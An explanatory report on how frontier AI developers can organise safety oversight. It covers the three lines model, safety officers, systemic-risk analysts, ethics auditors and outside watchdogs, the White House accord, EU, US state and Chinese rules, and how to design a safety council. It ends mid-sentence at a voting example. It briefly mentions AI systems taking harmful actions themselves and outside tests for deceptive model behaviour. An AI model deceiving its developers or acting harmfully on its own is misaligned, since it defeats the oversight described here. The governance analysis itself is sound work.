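# Oversight roles for frontier AI safety: safety officers, ethics auditors, systemic-risk analysts and third-party watchdogs

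## What a safety council does and which roles sit on it

A safety council is a standing body that reviews a frontier AI developer's risks and advises on, or decides, whether training, internal use or release may go ahead. Four roles supply most of the information it needs: an AI safety officer, a systemic-risk quantitative analyst, an ethics auditor and a third-party watchdog. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

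The decisions begin before the model is publicly known. A training run uses a great deal of computing power to build a model whose abilities nobody knows in advance, so the developer has to decide beforehand what to test during training and which results would make it stop. Once the model works, staff want to use it, often to write code or help build its successor. This internal use can cause harm even if the model is never released. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, name the risks of misuse inside the company, theft by attackers and harmful actions by the system itself.

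The release decision, which is the one outsiders see, usually includes who gets access, which safeguards apply, and how much the company publishes about the risks. When an incident occurs after release, someone has to decide quickly whether to restrict or withdraw the model, whom to tell, and when to resume normal service. These decisions recur often enough to justify a permanent body. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from the research group Epoch AI of one major model release roughly every 110 days, and a new committee formed for each release would spend much of that time learning the job.

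A safety council needs the knowledge of the team that built the model, which knows it best, but that team is poorly placed to judge the model's safety alone. Brundage and colleagues note that developers cannot fully anticipate what their systems will do in the outside world, and that close-knit teams tend to dismiss their own doubts. The company is also competing on capability and speed while it judges whether its own product is too dangerous to release, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Any competent newcomer can help find what the team has missed, but only a reviewer whose pay and prospects do not depend on the launch can help counter that pressure.

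There is some evidence that outside review finds safety problems. Brundage and colleagues cite two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose pre-release tests found problems that developers then fixed. It is unclear from these cases how many of the problems the companies would have caught themselves with another month. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in demand for assessment. But the conflict of interest inside a developer is easy to see without relying on their judgment.

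### The three lines model

Banks and other risk-heavy businesses have faced this conflict for decades. Many of them use the three lines model to divide the work. The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, set out the model in 2013 as "three lines of defense" and revised it in 2020. The model assigns responsibilities to people, but companies have to look elsewhere for a method of measuring risk and a rule for how much is too much.

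The first line takes and owns the risks. At an AI company, it consists of the research leads and product managers, and above them the executive in charge of research or product. Owning a risk means looking for it, testing for it, reducing it and being accountable for whatever risk remains. Splitting that ownership between two executives is usually a mistake, because each can assume the other is handling the risk.

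The second line oversees the people who own the risks. It consists of risk managers, and legal and compliance staff who advise but don't make the decisions. They bring expertise the builders lack, draft the policies and challenge the builders' conclusions. They are still part of management, so they too ultimately report to the chief executive.

The third line is internal audit, a unit that checks the work of both the builders and their overseers and reports to the board of directors. Who the unit reports to matters more than what it is called, because most outside directors work part-time and know mainly what the executives choose to tell them. Internal audit gives them information that management does not control. The board sits above all three lines. It delegates the running of the company to management and can replace the chief executive.

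Regulators, external auditors and independent testers are outside the company. They complement internal audit but are a bad substitute for it, because they typically see the company for a short period and it may withhold sensitive research from them.

Suppose the risk is that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The research lead has the model tested for that ability and trains it to refuse such requests. Risk staff ask whether the testers tried hard enough to get round the refusals, and whether the remaining danger is one the company has said it will accept. Internal audit then checks the records to see whether the tests took place before the release decision and on the version the company released, and whether the people who approved the release saw the bad results along with the good ones. An outside body may repeat the tests. The board wants to know whether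 anyone skipped a step.

The model has well-known weaknesses. Overseers may lack the technical skill to challenge a research team, or may work so closely with it that they come to share its appetite for risk. They may also see only what the builders show them without realising it. Extra layers of oversight can lead everyone to assume that someone else is in charge. Good evidence that the whole arrangement reduces harm is lacking even in finance, where it is most common, and the existing studies mostly cover only internal audit. The case for using it at AI companies therefore rests on the plausible argument that making a company write down who is responsible for each risk helps it find gaps before an accident.

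### The four roles

The AI safety officer is the named executive responsible for making the company follow its own safety policy. The officer belongs to the second line, and does not build the model or own its risks. The officer checks whether the people who own those risks have taken the steps the policy requires, and brings the case to the council when they have not.

The systemic-risk quantitative analyst, also a second-line role, estimates the likelihood and scale of severe harms from a model and states the uncertainty. "Systemic risk" is an EU legal term for a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July US bill from Rep. Trahan's office, uses the related term "catastrophic risk" and sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.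 The analyst estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, and the council compares it with the company's risk tolerance, the level the company has said in advance it will accept. Without such an estimate, several people may tell the council that a risk is "low" and each mean something different.

An ethics auditor checks a system or an organisation against stated ethical standards and reports on the evidence. Those standards need to be specific enough to test. An auditor can test a company's promise that its model will treat users alike whatever dialect they write in, but has little to check if the company has promised only to be responsible. An auditor employed in the company's internal audit team belongs to the third line, while one from a separate firm is external.

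A third-party watchdog is an outside organisation that examines a company's models or conduct and can report its findings to others. A consultant's findings, by contrast, may go no further than the client. One such watchdog is METR, which Gomez and colleagues describe as an independent research organisation that evaluates advanced systems for dangerous capabilities.

| Role and place | Question answered | Evidence used | Reports to | Power held |
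|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety officer (second line) | Has the company done what its safety policy requires before this step? | Test results, records of safeguards, the builders' own risk assessment | The chief executive, with a direct line to the board | Can refuse or delay approval where the policy allows it; otherwise takes the matter to the council or board |
| Systemic-risk quantitative analyst (second line) | How likely and how large are the severe harms, and how uncertain is the estimate? | Evaluation results, incident data, expert judgement | The safety officer, with a written estimate to the council | No veto; puts an estimate on record next to the risk tolerance |
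| Ethics auditor (third line or outside) | Does the system or organisation meet the ethical standards it has adopted? | Documents, logs, interviews and tests that the auditor has verified | The board's audit committee or, for an outside firm, the body that commissioned the audit | No veto; can issue an adverse finding that management has to answer |
| Third-party watchdog (outside) | Does someone with no stake in the launch reach the same conclusion? | Its own tests, plus whatever access the company grants | The council, and regulators or the public as far as its agreements permit | No authority inside the company; can publish, or warn an authority |

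The table shows a reasonable default, and companies can depart from it. Each role down the table has less power to delay a launch and more freedom to talk about it, which is a fair reason to want all four. These differences also affect who should be a full voting member of the council. The safety officer and the systemic-risk analyst can be. An ethics auditor or third-party watchdog who votes for a release will later have to check a decision they helped make, so it seems safer for them to attend and report without voting.

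### Evaluation, audit and assurance

People in the field often use these words loosely, and a company can gain undeserved credit from the confusion.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The result is a measurement, and by itself it settles nothing about whether the company behaved well. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, to cover the analysis of organisations as well as models.)

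An audit checks claims, systems or practices against a standard, using evidence the auditor has verified. For example, if a company's policy limits access to models above a certain hacking score to a short list of staff, an auditor would compare the accounts in the access logs with that list and report any that are not on it.

Assurance is a statement, backed by evidence and made with a given degree of confidence, that controls work or claims are true. The same auditor might tell the board, with reasonable confidence, that the access restriction worked throughout the year on the company's main computing clusters, and that the review did not cover a newly acquired cluster. The reliability of such a statement depends on the scope, access and methods behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose grading these in four levels.

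A developer can therefore have a strong evaluation but weak assurance. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a test of one component as if it settled the risk of the whole organisation. The model in the example might score low on hacking ability while its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are stored on a badly protected server. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks at frontier developers mostly covered narrow technical areas like these. Besides METR's work, they list tests for deceptive behaviour by Apollo Research, tests of cyber-attack ability by the security firm Irregular, and standard security certificates. They saw little evidence of assurance over how the companies govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

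### The titles in practice

No developer or published proposal appears to use exactly these four titles as a set, although a company could do so in its internal documents. The titles describe functions that companies divide among positions with other names.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes close to the three lines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign it must assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. Ownership fits the first line, monitoring the second and assurance the third, while oversight falls mainly to the board. The code prescribes no job titles. Under *The Frontier Act*, licensed outside bodies would assess the largest developers' safety frameworks and governance, as a third-party watchdog does. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in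 2026 is voluntary and has four layers of oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The implementation steps in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) include an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee, but no ethics auditor or risk analyst by name.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest match to a safety officer among developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' published policies, found that only Anthropic had such a post and gave it 75% on that criterion. The grade was not higher partly because the post combined two roles. Under the policy then in force, the officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions and also oversaw whether the company carried out the policy. Someone who approves a launch is partly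 responsible for it, so they can't be a wholly independent check on it. The same assessment gave Anthropic 10% for a committee advising management on risk, because the company asked internal and external experts for comments but had no standing advisory body.

Google DeepMind has a standing AGI Safety Council that reviews how the company applies its safety framework, according to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper critical of self-regulation. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) The paper objects that such a council is still part of the company it reviews and that the public cannot verify its conclusions. This is a fair objection to any internal council, however able its members, and it is the main argument for a watchdog that can report to people outside the company.

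Job titles vary even more outside the frontier developers. IBM Consulting's head of trustworthy AI mentioned AI governance leads and risk officers to Computer Weekly, while Frank Buytendijk of the research firm Gartner warned in the same publication against separating off what should be a management responsibility. His warning applies to frontier developers too. If the research lead comes to see safety as the officer's job, the company loses its first line of defence, because nobody is doing the safety work that the officer is meant to oversee.

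## What laws and the White House accord require of companies

As of December 2026, six leading American technology companies have promised to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check their AI safety controls. No American law yet requires this. Illinois will require an annual outside audit from January 2028, while California and New York require safety plans but no audit. The European Union has a binding law and a code of practice that companies can sign to help show they comply. China requires some AI developers to have an ethics committee.

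### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

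The companies committed to four layers of checks. First, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and must make sure the company acts on them.

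This is roughly the three lines model with an outside auditor added, but the accord is vague about where the internal team belongs. The board committee is to hear from "internal and external auditors", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That suggests a third-line team, independent of management, but a company could put the team under its head of research and still claim to have kept its promise.

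The external auditor's task is also narrow. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If a company designs a weak filter against questions about pathogens and the filter works as designed, an auditor who sticks to that wording will not report the weakness.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to National Law Review, it has no penalties, supervising agency or certification process. It also has no standards for an auditor's qualifications or independence, no requirement to publish the audit, and no instructions for a board committee that learns of a serious problem. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore commission very different audits and both comply with the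 accord.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and announced some dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord.

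These dates are useful because an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor and which one. But they are easy to meet because there is no date for a first audit report, so a signed contract and one committee meeting would satisfy the milestones for those two layers. The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so a company may sign the contract before anyone has settled what the auditor will check against.

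It is unclear how closely the government will watch. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. By 1 August, the administration had also completed a separate framework for voluntary federal reviews of advanced models, under an order Trump signed in June. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish that framework.

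### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act does not specify who inside the company should do this.

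The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to show compliance some other way. The signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on oversight roles, including who inside the company is responsible for risk. Meta declined to sign any of the code, though it has promised the White House an external auditor.

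Those rules are in Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter. It gives examples of suitable posts for each of the code's four kinds of responsibility:

- Oversight of the company's risk management goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another independent body such as a council.
- Ownership goes to executives such as the head of research or head of product, who pass parts of it down to the managers of particular research areas or products.
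- Support and monitoring, which includes carrying out risk assessments, goes to at least one executive such as a chief risk officer or a vice president for the safety and security framework.
- Assurance goes to someone such as a chief audit executive or head of internal audit, who tells the board or another independent body whether the risk work is adequate. An internal audit function supports this person, along with outside assurance where appropriate.

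A company can arrange things differently, but if it follows this pattern, it is presumed to have met the measure. Smaller companies have simpler options. The most demanding requirement bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development. The White House accord has no equivalent. Commitment 8 also requires signatories to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to let employees raise concerns without retaliation.

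The chapter requires signatories to run their own evaluations and also to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and the company must give them enough access, information and time.

A company can go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model whose risk the company has already found acceptable. The second is when the company searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception seems reasonable while there are few evaluators. The first is more troubling because the company itself judges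 whether the new model is as safe, and an external evaluator would be there to test that judgment.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, require the company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or take it off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for leaving a post in Commitment 8 empty, but the vacancy would make it harder for the company to prove that it manages systemic risk as the Act requires.

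### The shared template in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law closely follows the other two in its definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

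All three laws place their main duties on large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines these as developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Because of the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with few sales avoids the heaviest duties, even if its model is as dangerous as a large company's.

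Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe the company's internal governance and its use of third parties to assess risk. When the company releases a new model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to use any. SB 53 creates no oversight post inside the company. It also requires no audit, so it has no rules on auditors' conflicts of interest. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

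New York's law is similar. It has no audit requirement or conflict-of-interest rules for auditors either, but the state has created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The Illinois audit

The main thing Illinois added is an annual independent audit. The California and New York laws don't require one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, whichever is later, a developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

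The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the part of the Act that covers its framework, its public reports on new models, its statements about risk, and the summaries it regularly sends the state about risks from internal use. Because the company has to follow its own framework, the audit can catch broken promises as well as missing paperwork. Whistleblower protection and the 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents are in other parts of the Act, so the required audit covers them only where the company's framework also deals with them.

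The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as an auditor owning shares in the developer. They still let the company choose its auditor and decide whether to rehire it the next year, and they set no waiting period before audit team members can take jobs at the company.

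The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions are understandable for secrets such as model weights, but a company could also use them to slow down an auditor it dislikes.

The audit report has to describe any material deviations from the law, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. An auditor who finds that nobody senior is in charge, or that the person in charge has no authority, has to report it. This provision comes closer than any other in the state laws to requiring an AI safety officer, but it doesn't create the post or give anyone the power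 to stop a launch.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It has to describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy permits. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act still allows the company to redact the version they see, so they may have to judge the company without seeing the full report.

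The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can be fined if it fails to get the audit done, breaks its own framework or makes false statements about risk. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered by the law, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Such a fine is unlikely to deter a company from skipping a safety test that would delay a valuable launch. The published report may be a stronger deterrent, since customers, investors and courts can read it.

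The Illinois Act also lets the state agency accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in its place, if the federal rule requires independent audits that are equivalent or stricter. The White House accord probably would not qualify, because it is a voluntary commitment by companies with no federal requirement behind it.

Some duties start earlier. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement in Illinois that names a point of contact for official inquiries and two backups. The Act also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The company must share their reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. This could be one of the Act's more useful provisions for a board that otherwise hears about safety mainly from executives.

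### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate people who audit AI systems, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. In writing the criteria, the agency must consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest and whether its operations or management depend on the company it assesses. These organisations may charge the company a market rate but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. They must also report every year on changes in their funding that bear on their independence.

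The main sanction is loss of designation, for reasons such as a conflict of interest that impairs independence or a misleading audit report. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill as voluntary for developers. It may still give them a reason to seek an audit, because if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive.

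AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. By 1 January 2029 the same agency must open a public registry, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines that term as an audit of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. They also may not accept an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these requirements, presumably because their profession already regulates them.

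California has detailed rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois does require it but has no register of qualified auditors. A developer that operates in both states could sensibly use a California-designated auditor for its Illinois audit, though neither state requires this.

### China's ethics committees

China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations working in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI to have an ethics committee, but only if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the technology, ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. Some projects, such as developing algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, also need a second review by outside experts.

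This is the clearest legal requirement for an ethics role in any of these instruments. But the committee decides whether a project may go ahead, so it cannot also be that project's independent ethics auditor.

### Self-policing or mandatory audit

Supporters of the accord argue that the companies understand the technology best and have good reason to make it safe. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". In the accord, the signatories accept that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and earning public trust. Zuckerberg said the commitments should give people more confidence that each laboratory's technology will work as intended. National Law Review argues for leaving the details to companies and independent evaluators because rules prescribing particular safeguards could soon be obsolete.

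BSA, a software industry group, made a related case against SB 813. It argued that methods of auditing AI are still developing and vary with the system, the risk and the purpose of the assessment. If the state approves auditors now, it may favour particular methods before anyone knows which work best. BSA also objected that California was creating a class of approved auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit.

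Supporters of mandatory audits reply that published promises do little good if nobody checks whether companies keep them. Before SB 315 became law, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. Daniel Didech, the bill's chief sponsor in the Illinois House, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel. He argued that government built safeguards so that people could trust these technologies, rather than banning them or leaving them alone. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, so he would presumably consider an annual audit insufficient.

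BSA's objection is fair for tests of how dangerous a model is, because experts still disagree about methods. It has much less force against the Illinois audit. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised before release, or whether the executive supposedly in charge of safety could delay anything, without a settled science of AI risk. Financial auditors and compliance staff have done similar work for decades. However, a company with an undemanding framework can easily pass the Illinois audit, and the accord's "as intended" wording has the same flaw.

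The record of earlier voluntary pledges is mixed. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained commitments from AI companies on security testing and information sharing. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* found some evidence that the pledges had pushed companies to be more open about their progress, though it was unclear how much they would have done anyway. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said they would. This suggests that a pledge to one president can weaken when another takes office, and the 2026 accord is not legally binding either. The stronger argument for the accord is that it starts before the Illinois audits do. Through all of 2027, it will be the main reason for its American signatories to have an outside auditor.

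### Which roles the law requires

An outside auditor is the only one of the four roles that a binding law will require, in Illinois from 2028. The company hires this auditor and publishes the report, so the auditor is a limited kind of third-party watchdog. None of the laws requires a company to employ an ethics auditor of frontier models, an AI safety officer with the power to delay a launch, or a systemic-risk quantitative analyst. Several require risk assessments, and the EU code has signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be qualitative.

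| Instrument | Binding or voluntary | AI safety officer | Systemic-risk quantitative analyst | Ethics auditor | Third-party watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | No, but an internal team checks controls | No | No | External auditor or evaluator, with no duty to publish |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign, and helps show compliance with the binding AI Act | Close match in the executive who monitors risk | No post, but risk estimates | No, though internal audit gives assurance on systemic risk | External evaluators, with two exceptions |
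| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | No | No post, but risk assessments | No | No, but the company discloses any use of evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No | No post, but risk assessments | No | No audit, but a state office oversees developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | No post, but the auditor assesses senior personnel | No post, but risk assessments | No | Annual independent auditor |
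| California SB 813 | Voluntary for developers | No | No | No | State-designated auditors, if a company wants one |
| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors from January 2029 | No | No | No duty to hire one | No duty to hire one, but auditors must register |
| China's ethics-review measures | Binding for sensitive research | No | No | Ethics committee that approves projects | No, but outside experts review some projects |
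| Required of frontier developers by any of these laws? | | No | No | No | Yes, an auditor in Illinois from 2028 |

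## Setting up the council: members, powers and reporting lines

The founder of a safety council must decide what kind of body it will be before choosing its members. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) sort the design decisions into five groups: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They define an ethics board as a body that advises and monitors a company's directors on ethical questions, but most of their options apply equally to a safety council. They recommend no single design because companies differ too much, though some options are clearly weaker than others.

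### Legal form

The simplest council is a committee of employees. It costs little to set up, and its members already know whom to ask when a test result looks odd. But management can dismiss the members or dissolve the committee at any time. In 2022 Twitter fired several members of its ethical AI team, which effectively ended the team.

A council can also be a committee of the company's board of directors, as the White House accord requires. Directors already have authority over management, so executives have to take such a committee seriously. But few directors could understand a technical evaluation without help.

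The most independent form is a separate legal entity. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram, is set up this way. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a company, and that company contracts with the people who hear the cases. Meta pays the trust several years in advance, which makes it harder to cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. Such a body could also serve several AI developers and build up expertise that none of them would pay for alone. However, a separate body takes longer to learn what is happening inside a company, and few companies will give an outsider that much power.

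Anthropic has a different kind of trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. A trust like this affects who oversees the company, but the company still needs somebody to review each model.

For most developers, the best compromise is probably a board committee, which has the authority, supported by a technical group of employees who have the knowledge. The council should report to the full board and send the chief executive a copy, so that no executive can soften a finding before the directors read it.

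### Advisory or binding decisions

Management can ignore an advisory council, so the council's advice helps most when the directors already take the risk seriously and need the advice least.

It is hard to make a council's decisions binding. If a company breaks a contractual promise to obey its council, it will normally owe compensation, but a court will not usually force it to obey. Rights that come from a special class of shares or from the company's charter are typically enforceable. Schuett and colleagues knew of no company that had amended its charter for this purpose.

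A council without legal power can still publish its objections, and its members can resign. Staff may threaten to leave, and shareholders may pressure the directors. These tactics can work, but a member can resign only once, and a company in a hurry may accept a week of bad press to launch early.

A reasonable middle course is to let the council delay a release for a fixed period, say 30 days, while staff run further tests. The full board could end the delay early, but only by a recorded vote with written reasons. The charter should give the council the same power over large training runs and internal use.

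### Members, appointment and removal

Existing ethics boards have between 5 and 22 members. A small council can meet at short notice and talk frankly, but one member with a conflict of interest does more damage on a small council than on a large one. Most councils need technical, ethical and legal knowledge, as well as some senior members, because executives tend to listen to senior people.

Outsiders can object more freely than insiders but understand the systems less well. Many of the outsiders who do understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or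 in any model evaluations. He is clearly qualified, and if the council's founder rejected everyone with such a history, few candidates would be left. It seems better to limit people like him to a minority of the council and to publish their past and present ties.

The time council members can give matters as much as their talent. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the board held two official meetings a year. Two meetings may be enough for general advice, but they are not enough to review a frontier model properly.

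Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, proposes a second chamber, elected by the staff, alongside the shareholders' board. The two would choose top management together, and the staff chamber could veto the company's main strategic decisions. She argues that regulators always learn about a new system later than the people building it, and that protecting whistleblowers does too little to correct this. Large German companies already give elected workers half the seats on their supervisory boards, although the shareholders choose the chair, who has the deciding vote. The proposal makes good use of what staff know, but employees who own shares also gain from a successful launch, so a staff chamber could not replace outside members. One or two council seats elected by staff would bring some of the benefit with much less upheaval.

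The first appointments can ruin a council. In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose members included Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company. Employees petitioned to remove them. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest on Twitter, and Google shut the council down a week after announcing it. The case shows that a council needs the trust of the company's staff from the first day. Founders need not avoid controversial members, since a council whose members all agree is not much use. A separate formation committee, with enough time to check candidates and explain its choices, would probably have foreseen the trouble.

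After that, the council should choose new members itself or at least nominate them. If management fills every vacancy, it can gradually turn a critical council into a friendly one. Fixed terms also help. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, for example, serve three-year terms and can renew twice. The charter should allow removal only for a serious reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and only by a special majority. It should forbid removing members for how they voted.

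### What members must see

An inside council gets much of its information by default, while an outside one depends on what the company chooses to share. Management can mislead either kind without lying, by sending documents late or burying a bad result in a long appendix. The founder should therefore list in the charter the documents the council must receive.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, is a useful starting point. Staff prepare a Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them. If a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, they also prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each and how well it works, the residual risk, and any limits on the information.

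A council should also be able to see the raw results behind such reports, call in the people who ran the tests, and pay for tests of its own. Internal auditors and outside assessors are likely to be its most objective sources. Members should compare several sources, because management reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' reports too pessimistic.

Staff also need to know what they may tell the council. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published an open letter asking its directors and safety bodies to preserve the company's ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it had fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Outsiders can't easily judge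 that dispute, but a charter can at least state that giving test results to the council is never a breach of confidentiality.

The right to information has to include plans as well as finished work. Axon did not consult its ethics board before announcing in June 2022 that it would develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools. Nine of the 11 members resigned, which in effect ended the board after three years. Axon had paid its experts and given them staff support, but it could still bypass them on a decision of obvious ethical importance. A charter can prevent this by barring the company from announcing certain kinds of project until the council has given a written opinion.

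### How the council votes

The voting rule sets how many members must object to stop a release. Consider a hypothetical council of five, and assume for now that its members reach their views independently. Each member spots a fatal flaw with probability 0.6 and wrongly objects to a sound model with probability 0.1.

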